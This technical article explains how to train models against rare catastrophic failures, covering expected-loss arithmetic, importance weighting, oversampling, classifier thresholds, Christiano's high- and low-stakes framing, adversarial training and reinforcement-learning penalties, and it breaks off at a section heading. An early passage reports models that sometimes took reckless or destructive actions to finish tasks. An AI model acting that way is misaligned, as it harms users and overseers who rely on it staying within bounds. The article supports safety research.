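# Training on rare catastrophic cases: oversampling, adversarial examples and measuring the failures that remain

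## Why rare catastrophes get lost in training, and how to state the target

Training on rare catastrophic cases is a family of machine learning methods for preventing mistakes that almost never happen but do severe harm when they do. Standard training optimises average performance, which can be excellent even when the model still makes such mistakes. To reduce them, developers can give these cases extra weight, collect more of them, or have an adversary (a person or a program) search for inputs on which the current model fails.

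A *catastrophic failure* is an output or action so harmful that even one in deployment is unacceptable. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The *failure rate* is the probability of a catastrophic failure per use, under a stated distribution of inputs. The *base rate* is how often the rare case occurs in data that nobody has selected or enriched.

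Current language models can perform well on average and still behave badly in rare cases. Anthropic reported in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) that the model had reached unprecedented reliability, but that in the rare cases when it failed, it sometimes took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Whether or not any of these incidents counts as a catastrophe, they would barely change an average score.

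### How the average hides a rare failure

A *loss* is a number that scores how bad a model's output is on one example. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *expected loss*, which is the average loss over all cases, weighted by their probability. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving feedback, training usually adjusts the system to increase the expected value of a *scalar reward*, a single number for each episode. Both approaches combine everything the designer cares about into one probability-weighted sum.

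Take a model with two faults. It makes an ordinary error on 5% of uses, at a cost of 1 unit each time. Once in a million uses it fails catastrophically, at a cost of 10,000. Their contributions to the expected loss are:

- ordinary error: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- catastrophic failure: 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01

Cutting the ordinary error from 5% to 4% therefore improves the expected loss exactly as much as removing the catastrophe altogether. This assumes that the loss counts the catastrophe as 10,000. If it counts every error as 1, the catastrophe contributes only 0.000001, fifty thousand times less than the ordinary error. With a scalar reward, training can even favour behaviour that introduces the catastrophe. A shortcut that earns an extra 0.02 per episode but brings the one-in-a-million failure with it still raises the expected reward by 0.01.

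A designer who regards even one such failure as unacceptable does not believe that 10,000 ordinary errors would be just as bad, so assigning the failure a loss of 10,000 understates the designer's own view. If 10,000 were the right figure, it would be correct for the failure to get a fifth of the attention that the ordinary error gets.

There is a separate problem, which a better number would not fix. Training never computes the expected loss. It works from samples: the procedure draws a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the loss on the batch falls), takes a small step, and repeats. A case that is missing from the examples contributes nothing to any gradient. A million random examples contain one instance of the failure on average, but the chance that they contain none at all is

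(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

When the training sample contains no instance of the failure, multiplying the loss for that failure by a thousand changes nothing, because no term in the sum represents it. A single instance helps only a little. With batches of 1,000, it appears in one batch out of the thousand and raises that batch's average loss from about 0.05 to about 10. Many training procedures cap the size of a single update, which removes most of that signal.

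The objective may give the failure too little weight, or the sample may never contain it, and either can happen without the other. A hundred million examples would include about a hundred instances of a one-in-a-million failure, but if each added only 1 to the loss, the model could still fail to learn them when fitting them reduces accuracy elsewhere. If each added ten million, the failure would dominate the expected loss, but a sample of a million examples would still have a 37% chance of containing no instances. Reweighting helps when the objective gives the failure too little weight, but a sample that lacks the failure needs more data or a deliberate search for it.

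The training sample can lack catastrophic cases for different reasons. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) noted that inputs in deployment may be unlike the training data, because the domain has shifted or because someone is attacking the system. Even without a shift, a failure may be too improbable to have appeared in the sample. A model may still handle the unseen case correctly by generalising from ordinary examples, but ordinary training doesn't check whether it does, or correct it if it doesn't.

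### Filters, thresholds and two kinds of error

The safeguard is often a classifier, a second model that scores each output for harm. The system rejects any output that scores above a chosen *threshold*. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and adds false positives.

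Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful outputs are rare. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time, but its false negative rate is 100%.

The failure rate of the whole system differs from the classifier's false negative rate because it also depends on how often the generator proposes harmful outputs. If a generator proposes 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier with a false negative rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 25% lets through one harmful output and about 75,000 harmless ones. Roughly one released output in 75,000 is therefore harmful. If the generator proposed harmful outputs ten times as often, the same classifier would let through about ten times as many.

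### High stakes and low stakes

Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defined the problem precisely and tested their definition on a filter for injuries in generated stories. A *high-stakes reliability* setting has an average-case performance metric, which measures how well the system does its intended job, and a notion of catastrophic failure. The goal is to avoid catastrophic failures in deployment while keeping average performance good. Without the performance metric the problem would be trivial, because a system could avoid every catastrophe by refusing every request.

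The setting also includes an oversight process that can recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training, but may cost too much to run on every output in deployment. Ziegler and colleagues imagined people closely examining tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system would produce hundreds of millions. If the developer could afford to run oversight on every output, it could block each catastrophe as it arose.

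This set-up goes back to Christiano's 2016 post, in which an oracle judges transcripts (records of what the system observed and did) during training but is unavailable once the system is deployed. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training against catastrophes can begin before the system has any contact with the real world. Christiano scored the system separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on its total reward provided that no catastrophe occurs. This separation prevents a small routine gain from offsetting a catastrophe.

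The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the same structure in symbols. Let M(x) be the action that a model M suggests on input x, let D be the distribution of inputs, and let C be a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D.

The weak point is the overseer, which may not recognize every catastrophe. The Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, says it does not yet know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger. Christiano raised the related worry that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He proposed using a team of humans and AI more competent than the system in training as the judge. Assuming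 that the overseer can recognize catastrophes is reasonable for tasks where people can easily see the harm, but for other tasks it ignores a large part of the difficulty.

In a later post, *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano described the opposite setting. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while. Its developers do not have to anticipate the hard cases, because they can train it on the new inputs and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

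The formal version shows where this breaks down. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a mistake. The low-stakes goal is a total shortfall of order ρk√T compared with a well-behaved model. Dividing by T gives ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks as the system stays in use. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a hundred million decisions, that comes to 0.01 per decision, leaving aside constant factors. Raise ρ to 10,000 and it comes to 100 per decision, a guarantee worth nothing if a typical decision is worth about 1. (Proofs of such bounds need convex losses, which neural networks do not have; Christiano argues only heuristically that something similar should hold for them.)

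The delay before a failure is corrected matters as much as the harm it does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, with a week between updates, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 7,000 times before the first correction. That may be tolerable if each instance is a minor annoyance, but if even one would be a catastrophe, developers have to correct the problem before deployment.

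The low-stakes assumption rules out sudden, irreversible loss, but Christiano was explicit that it does not guarantee safety. A situation can also deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand.

### From deployment volume to a target rate

"Never" is not a rate that anyone can measure, so a practical target starts from the number of uses. If each of n independent uses fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

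1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than np. To keep that chance below some acceptable level d, it is enough that

p ≤ d/n.

For n = ten million uses and an acceptable chance of any failure of d = 1%, the target failure rate per use, p, is about d/n = 0.01/10,000,000 = 10⁻⁹, or one failure per billion uses. This approximation is very close for small d, and the chance of any failure is at most np even if the failures are not independent.

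Real inputs differ in risk, so a failure rate needs a stated distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues gave each query its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour, and computed the chance of at least one failure as one minus the product of the (1 − p) terms. In practice a few very risky queries can account for most of the total. Suppose that one kind of request makes up a millionth of the traffic and fails once in a thousand times, while everything else is safe. The overall rate is 10⁻⁹, which meets the target. If that request grows to a thousandth of the traffic, the rate rises to 10⁻⁶, and ten million uses will produce about ten failures even though the model has not changed.

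Ten million uses is also a small deployment by current standards. OpenAI reports more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If a billion people each made one request, the same 1% allowance would require a rate of 10⁻¹¹, and one request a day for a year would require about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) puts evaluations at thousands or even millions of inputs, compared with billions after deployment.

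Commercial aviation has worked with a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for decades. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to British regulators and the Concorde. The regulators started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of such accidents, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A developer who has several kinds of catastrophe to prevent can divide the total allowance in the same way. If the total is 10⁻⁹ and there are twenty kinds, each gets 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

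The comparison has limits. The FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. Aviation engineers typically reach such small figures by multiplying the probabilities of independent faults. For example, two faults with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ coincide with probability 10⁻⁹. A single neural network has no obvious independent parts whose failure rates engineers could measure and multiply. Verifying such a low rate by random sampling would take billions of labelled outputs. Ziegler and colleagues proposed instead measuring the failure rate on examples that adversaries wrote to cause failures, and the effort it takes to find a new failure.

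### A definition that labellers can apply

All these rates depend on someone deciding which outputs are catastrophic. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and labellers wrongly mark one harmless output in a thousand as catastrophic. A million labelled outputs then produce about 1,000 false reports and one true one. The measured rate mostly reflects labelling errors, and a model trained on those reports learns mostly from the same errors.

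The FAA defines a catastrophic condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane, and specifies that "multiple" means two or more. For their story filter, Ziegler and colleagues wrote a rule that counted any new injury to a living person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, on the most natural reading of the text. New labellers had to match the researchers' answers on ten examples, and the researchers audited a share of the later work. Even so, pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary test examples, or nearly 4,000 per million. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, and a more trusted auditor settled each one, but disagreements at that rate would far outnumber failures that occur once in a million examples.

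The disagreement rose to 10.2% on adversarial examples. An adversary has to find text that the classifier accepts but that still counts as harmful, and it is easy to look for such text near the edge of the definition. The project's contractors did tend to submit borderline cases. It therefore helps to distinguish these from *egregious failures*, which any observer would recognise at once. A fall in borderline failures may be only weak evidence of a fall in egregious ones, which are usually the reason for calling something a catastrophe.

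Before labellers start counting failures, the definition must also specify whether they should judge the system's decision or the outcome. Christiano would mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision, and only if its observations were plausible ones that it could fairly be expected to handle. A reader of the post pointed out that if the target depends only on outcomes and the environment can do anything, no system can meet it, because some environments produce the bad outcome whatever the system does. Under Christiano's test, a car fails if it speeds through a residential street and hits a pedestrian, but not if it could not have stopped for someone who fell into its path.

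## Weighting and oversampling rare cases in supervised training

In supervised training, a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as stories that a person has marked harmful or harmless. If the harmful examples have too little influence on training, the developer can give their loss more weight or show them to the model more often. Both fixes take little work, and their effect on small models is well understood. With large neural networks, the effect depends on how long training runs and whether the network can fit every example.

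### The importance-weighted loss

Let p(x) be the probability of example x in deployment and q(x) its probability in the training data. The two differ whenever a developer has gone out and collected harmful examples. The developer wants the average loss under p but has samples only from q. An *importance weight* of p(x)/q(x) on each example closes the gap, because q cancels when we sum over all possible examples:

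Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · loss(x).

The weighted average over the training set may be too high or too low in any one sample, but it is right on average. A second factor, c(x), expresses how costly a mistake on x would be, so the full weight is

w(x) = c(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful in deployment, and the developer has built a training set in which half are. The sampling correction is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for harmful examples and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for harmless ones. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the weight on harmful examples rises to 2. The two weights are then almost equal, so training on the balanced set without weights already treats a missed harm as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who balances the data and also multiplies the loss on harmful examples by 1,000 has set that ratio at about a million,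 perhaps without meaning to.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is, so no weight can make up for a type of failure that is missing from the training set.

Very large weights also make training erratic. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe the plain weight as unbiased but numerically unstable on small samples, and list two milder versions. One raises the weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that with λ = 0.5 a weight of 1,000 becomes about 32. The other divides p(x) by a blend of the two distributions, (1 − λ)q(x) + λp(x), which keeps the weight below 1/λ. Both are more stable but introduce some bias. That bias usually makes it harder to train against catastrophes, because it shrinks the largest weights most, and those are the ones the developer gave to the worst cases.

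### Effective sample size, gradient noise and memorisation

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in a dataset. If the losses are independent and equally variable, a weighted average of them is as precise as a plain average of

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

examples. This is the *effective sample size*. Take ten rare examples of weight 1,000 among 10,000 ordinary ones of weight 1. The weights sum to 20,000 and their squares to 10,010,000, so n_eff = 400,000,000/10,010,000, or about 40. The developer has 10,010 examples and the precision of 40. Raising the weight to 10,000 leaves about 12, and still larger weights bring the figure down towards ten, the number of rare examples. With a hundred rare examples of weight 100, which carry the same total weight, it would be about 396.

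Repeating each rare example 1,000 times does not raise the effective sample size, because the copies contain nothing new. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that oversampling by 1,000 and multiplying the loss by 1,000 give the same gradient when averaged over the whole dataset, but the two methods behave differently in small batches. Suppose ten of 10,000 examples are rare. With loss weights, a batch of 100 contains a rare example about a tenth of the time, and that example has about ten times the weight of the other 99 combined. With oversampling, rare examples make up about half of every batch. If all gradients are about the same size before weighting, their mean square is about 250 times larger with loss weights than with oversampling, a factor equal to the actual sample size divided by the effective one.

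Li and colleagues compared loss weighting with oversampling on a translation model that learned Czech from 56 million sentence pairs and Romanian from 600,000. The size of the gradient varied more between batches with loss weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with oversampling (0.62). The model learned faster with oversampling, though with enough training both methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

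Noise of this kind limits the *learning rate*, the size of each training step. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) analysed a one-parameter problem with two groups of examples, each with its own minimum, in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. When the two groups matter about equally, training with loss weights stays near the rarer group's minimum only if the learning rate is below about four times that group's share of the data, or 0.004 for a share of one in a thousand. With resampling the limit is 2, whatever the share. In one simulation, the group that should have had 60% of the influence made up only 10% of the sample. Training started very close to the better minimum. With loss weights it jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while with resampling it stayed near the better one.

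Oversampling can make a model memorise the few examples it keeps seeing. In the translation experiments, a heavily oversampled model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore oversampled heavily at first and then returned to natural proportions. This raised scores on the smallest languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores on the largest by 0.2 points. The method seems poorly suited to catastrophes, because the second phase restores the proportions that gave the rare case too little weight.

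How many times a dataset can usefully be repeated in training depends on what other data it is mixed with. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 language models, of 101 million to 805 million parameters, on a small specialised dataset mixed with plentiful general text. The best number of repetitions rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual rule of thumb of about four for training on a single repeated dataset. Larger models began to overfit sooner, though they reached a lower loss before they did. The repeated datasets contained tens of millions of words of German or mathematics, so repeating ten examples a thousand times is far outside the range tested.

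A developer can also combine oversampling with loss weighting. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* that a loss weight should reflect how much a type of data matters and how reliable it is, while the sampling rate should be higher where gradients vary more. In the example above, oversampling the ten rare cases by a factor of 50 and multiplying their loss by 20 still gives them 1,000 times the influence. The noise factor falls from about 250 to between 5 and 6, and each rare example appears 50 times per pass instead of 1,000. This does little to prevent memorisation, though, because the total influence of those ten examples is unchanged.

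Label reliability also matters when choosing weights. In linear regression, the best weight for a data source is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in its labels. In the previous section's example, labellers wrongly mark one harmless example in a thousand as harmful, so a weight of 1,000 on the examples marked harmful would multiply ten false harms along with the ten true ones.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

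For a classifier that accepts or rejects outputs, costs can enter after training instead. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule. Let P be the probability that an output is harmful. Count the cost of rejecting a harmless output as 1 and the cost of accepting a harmful one as c, each measured against making the right decision. Accepting then has an expected cost of cP, and rejecting has an expected cost of 1 − P. Rejecting is cheaper when

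P > 1/(1 + c).

At a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so the filter should reject an output that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

The targets in the previous section are hard to meet with this rule. If the probabilities are right, a threshold of 0.001 guarantees only that each accepted output has at most a 0.1% chance of being harmful. To guarantee at most a one-in-a-billion chance for each accepted output using the threshold alone, the developer would need to set it at 10⁻⁹, which requires a cost ratio of about a billion.

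Oversampling shifts the probabilities themselves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is harmful, P/(1 − P), equal the odds before anyone looks at it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in its text. Showing harmful examples k times as often multiplies the first factor by k and leaves the second alone. The trained classifier's odds are therefore k times too high for deployment, and dividing them by k undoes the distortion. If P′ is the classifier's output, the corrected probability is

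P = P′ / (P′ + k(1 − P′)).

With k = 1,000, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1/1,001, and an output of 0.9 to about 0.009. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the uncorrected output is therefore equivalent to using Elkan's threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would count the cost twice and raise the effective ratio to about a million.

The correction assumes that oversampling changed the number of harmful examples but not the mix of kinds. Random duplication meets this assumption, but adding examples that an adversary wrote to fool the classifier breaks it, because they overrepresent the strangest cases. No single value of k will then correct the odds.

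### When moving the threshold is enough

Elkan concluded that changing the balance of the training data makes little difference to standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. Bayesian classifiers of that period modelled each class separately, so duplicating one class's examples changed only the estimate of how common that class was. Elkan therefore advised training on the data as given and setting the decision threshold afterwards. Zhao, comparing weighting with threshold adjustment, notes that weighting takes considerably more computing when the decision-maker is unsure of the misclassification costs, because each new estimate requires retraining.

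Changing the threshold can replace weighting only if the classifier already ranks inputs well, because a threshold only moves a cut-off along that ranking. In one of Elkan's cases, the decision-tree program C4.5 was trained on data in which one class was rare, and it often pruned its tree to a single node that labelled every input as the common class. Such a tree gives every input the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

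Ranking also suffers when a model is too simple to fit all of the data. A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where the errors fall. A large weight on the rare region makes the line fit that region well and the ordinary cases worse. Changing the threshold after training can't achieve this.

The scores also have to be accurate at the very low end, because a filter with a threshold of 0.001 must distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out that the true probabilities are unknown in practice, so shifting the threshold by the theoretical amount is a heuristic. Elkan suggested finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier's probabilities are unreliable but its ranking is sound. That works for a ratio of 10 to 1, but at a million to one the experiment would need more harmful examples than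 most developers have.

A model that writes stories or takes actions has no built-in threshold for accepting or rejecting outputs. Its developer can add a filter, or change the model itself by weighting the training examples.

### Why weights can stop mattering in large networks

Weights change where the straight line falls because it cannot fit every example. A large network often can, and once it does, there is no trade-off between errors on different training examples for the weights to affect.

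Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how class weights affect a trained network's predictions. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Each network trained for 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the data, and they repeated every setting from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number, and accuracy without regularisation was between 80% and 85% across the range of weights.

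The 17 differently weighted versions also usually agreed about individual images. After a majority vote over each version's nine random starts, they gave a test image the same label 82% of the time on average. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The vote smooths out some randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but changing the relative weight 65,000-fold seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random seed.

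In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class and weighted the losses to compensate. The network still favoured the class with more images. The pattern also held when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. However, the effect of the most extreme weights on BERT took more than a hundred epochs to wear off, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

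The explanation lies in the *margin*, which is how far the classifier's score for an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. For common classification losses, the loss on an example with a large margin m is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 1,000 has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This reduction is large early in training, when margins are near 1. But once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps lowering all the losses by scaling up the network's scores. When margins reach 700, a reduction of 6.9 is only about 1%. The boundary drifts towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. The effect of oversampling fades in the same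 way, because duplicates sit in the same places as the originals.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the data, a linear classifier converges to the widest-gap boundary whatever the weights. They proved a related result for a class of neural networks with very weak regularisation. For linear classifiers, their bound on the distance from the widest-gap boundary shrinks like 1/log t after t training steps, and the weights affect only the constant in front. The bound shrinks so slowly that halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights can therefore still affect a network that stops training at a practical point, even if they do not affect the limit. Xu and colleagues also showed that if a linear classifier cannot separate the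 data, the weights still determine the solution on the part that it cannot separate.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small scale and found the same early effect on images and the same fading on separable data. In simpler models, however, weights corrected an imbalance, and the correction remained after 10,000 epochs.

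### Remedies for vanishing weights

The derivation suggests that the weights would keep more of their effect if the margins stopped growing. L2 regularisation limits this growth by penalising large parameters, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and which developers often use for the same purpose, restored none, as expected, because it doesn't penalise large parameters. With L2, however, the influence of a 1,000-fold weight depends on the strength of the penalty, which nobody chose with the harm from different errors in mind.

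Early stopping has the same flaw. It preserves whatever effect the weights have when training stops, so the effective cost ratio also depends on the number of epochs. Xu and colleagues add that although both methods preserve some of the weights' effect, neither necessarily makes the classifier better on new data.

Another approach is to require a larger margin for the rare class. Requiring a fixed extra margin Δ turns the loss into e^(−(m − Δ)), which is equivalent to a weight of e^Δ, and its effect fades during training like that of any other weight. Requiring a margin s times as large, by replacing m with m/s for rare examples, has an effect that does not fade. In the limit, the boundary of a linear classifier lies s times as far from the nearest rare example as from the nearest common one. With s = 3, it sits three-quarters of the way across the gap towards the harmless examples. The extra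 room helps only with new harmful cases that are close to the rare examples in the training set.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, which Salmani and colleagues trace to work by Sagawa and others in 2020, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss, so the overall average cannot hide a rare group's high loss. The developer has to know the groups in advance and label them. If the network fits every training example, every group's loss falls to nearly zero and there is no worst group to favour, so the method also needs regularisation or early stopping, for the same reason as ordinary weights. A group of ten examples may also have a low average loss simply because the network has memorised all ten.

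Removing common examples does change the result. When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class and continued to do so. Unlike weighting, deletion changes which examples lie nearest the boundary between the classes. It also discards information about ordinary cases. With ten harmful examples and 10,000 harmless ones, matching the two classes means discarding 9,990 harmless examples, and a filter trained on the ten that remain will probably reject a great many harmless stories. Keeping 1,000 of the 10,000 discards less, and the odds correction applies with k = 10.

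### Language models trained for about one pass

The effect of example weights vanishes only if the network fits its training set. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model is trained on most of its text about once. No model can predict the next word perfectly, so its loss stays well above zero and the weights should continue to affect what it learns.

In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. They used the same 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order in every run, and changed only the loss weights. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27.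 Larger weights improved arithmetic further, but eventually the models lost some general knowledge.

The effect did not fade with longer training either. With weights set automatically by a rule and computer code added to the mixture, the average gain across five tests was 5.90 points after 120 billion tokens and 7.84 after 240 billion. The longer run drew about 15 billion tokens of mathematics from a pool of 17.2 billion, so it made roughly one pass at most through that data. Most of these figures come from single runs, but a gain of 17 points on GSM8K is too large to attribute to chance.

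The size of the weights explains most of the difference between these results and the finding that oversampling beats loss weights. A weight of 2 on an eighth of the data leaves an effective sample size of 92%, so it adds little noise, whereas a weight of 1,000 on ten examples left 0.4%. Even moderate weights can cause trouble when an algorithm adjusts them during training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) calls two well-known methods of this kind, DoReMi and DoGE, notoriously unstable because the measurements vary so much from batch to batch.

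The pretraining results are only weak evidence about a harm that appears once in a million documents, because mathematics made up an eighth of the data in the first experiment and the aim there was a better average score. They do show that Byrd and Lipton's result is no reason to dismiss weighting in pretraining. That result is a more serious concern for safety classifiers and for fine-tuning on small curated datasets, where a model may train on a few thousand examples many times and fit all of them.

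### Signs that weighting is failing

The most direct way to check whether a weight still affects the model is to change it and compare predictions on held-out examples. If multiplying the weight by ten changes the predictions no more than a new random seed does, the weight has stopped working. Repeating the comparison at several points in training will show whether the weight had an effect earlier and lost it, in which case regularisation or a shorter run may restore that effect.

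Memorisation appears as a gap in loss between rare examples in the training set and rare examples held out of it. If the training loss on rare examples falls to almost zero while the held-out loss levels off or rises, giving them more weight will make the problem worse. Near-copies of training examples in the held-out set will hide the gap. The held-out set also has to be large enough to be informative, because with ten harmful examples, a single miss raises the false negative rate from 0% to 10%.

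A weighted classifier may also miss fewer harms only because it rejects more of everything. The developer can check this by lowering the unweighted classifier's threshold until both classifiers have the same false positive rate, then comparing their false negative rates. If those also match, the weighting has only had the effect of lowering the threshold, which the developer could have done without another training run.

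If the gradient becomes much larger during training whenever a rare example appears, any cap on update size is cancelling most of that example's weight. For example, a weight of 1,000 has about the same effect as a weight of five if updates are limited to five times their usual size. Oversampling avoids this because it spreads the same influence over many ordinary steps.

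## Penalising rare failures in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, the developer chooses the examples and can add more of the rare ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and training rewards or penalises whatever it produces. Giving catastrophic failures a very large negative reward often changes little, because the model has to produce a failure before it can receive the penalty, and because some common training procedures cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

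### Successful training sees fewer failures

A *policy* is the rule by which a model chooses what to do. For a language model, it is the probability p(s) of producing each output s. *Policy gradient* methods sample outputs from the current policy and change its parameters in the direction

average of (r(s) − b) · ∇ log p(s),

where r(s) is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log p(s) is the direction that makes s more likely. An output that scores below the baseline becomes less likely, but only if it is in the sample. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the probability of an unsampled output can fall only indirectly. Training may raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for this one, or it may penalise similar outputs and generalise.

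A model with only two possible outputs shows how slow this becomes. One output is a failure with probability p and reward −C, and the other is harmless with reward 0. Let z be the log-odds of the failure, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is −Cp, and its slope with respect to z is −Cp(1 − p), which shrinks along with p. With a learning rate of η and a starting probability of p₀, the failure rate after t steps is roughly

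p ≈ 1/(1/p₀ + ηCt).

With ηC = 1, reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% takes about 90 steps, and reducing it from 10% to one in a million takes about a million steps. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the last.

In this formula, multiplying the penalty C by a thousand divides the time by a thousand. But the formula averages over infinitely many samples. With batches of 250 outputs and a failure rate of one in a million, only about one batch in 4,000 contains a failure. Raising C makes the update from that batch bigger but has no effect on the others, as with a large loss weight.

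### Agents that forget catastrophes

A penalty can also stop working after the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to predict the total future reward of each action. These agents usually train on a buffer of recent experience. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, the catastrophic episodes drop out of the buffer, later updates overwrite what the network learned from them, and the agent can repeat the mistake. Keeping all past experience only slows this forgetting, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data.

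Lipton and colleagues showed this with a toy game in which an agent on a hill earns more for standing higher, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent quickly learned to stay clear of the edge, but with more training it began to walk uphill all the time. In another simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent settled into a constant rate of failures.

Their remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, stored separately, so that it does not forget the dangerous ones. The agent then receives a penalty in proportion to the predicted danger. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. An agent that replayed the catastrophic states more often, but had no fear model, did no better than the ordinary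 agent. Oversampling the moment of failure seems to teach too little about the steps that lead to it. In the pole task, even a warning five steps ahead came too late for the agent to correct course, so they extended it to twenty.

The added penalty need not lower the average reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a penalty of λ lowers it by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.004. However, the fear model did not always reduce failures. On the Atari game Seaquest, the agent scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate.

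These were small agents, and policy gradient training of language models usually uses fresh samples instead of an old buffer. The same problem still arises, though, because once a model stops failing, its fresh samples contain no failures for training to penalise.

### Normalisation cancels the size of the penalty

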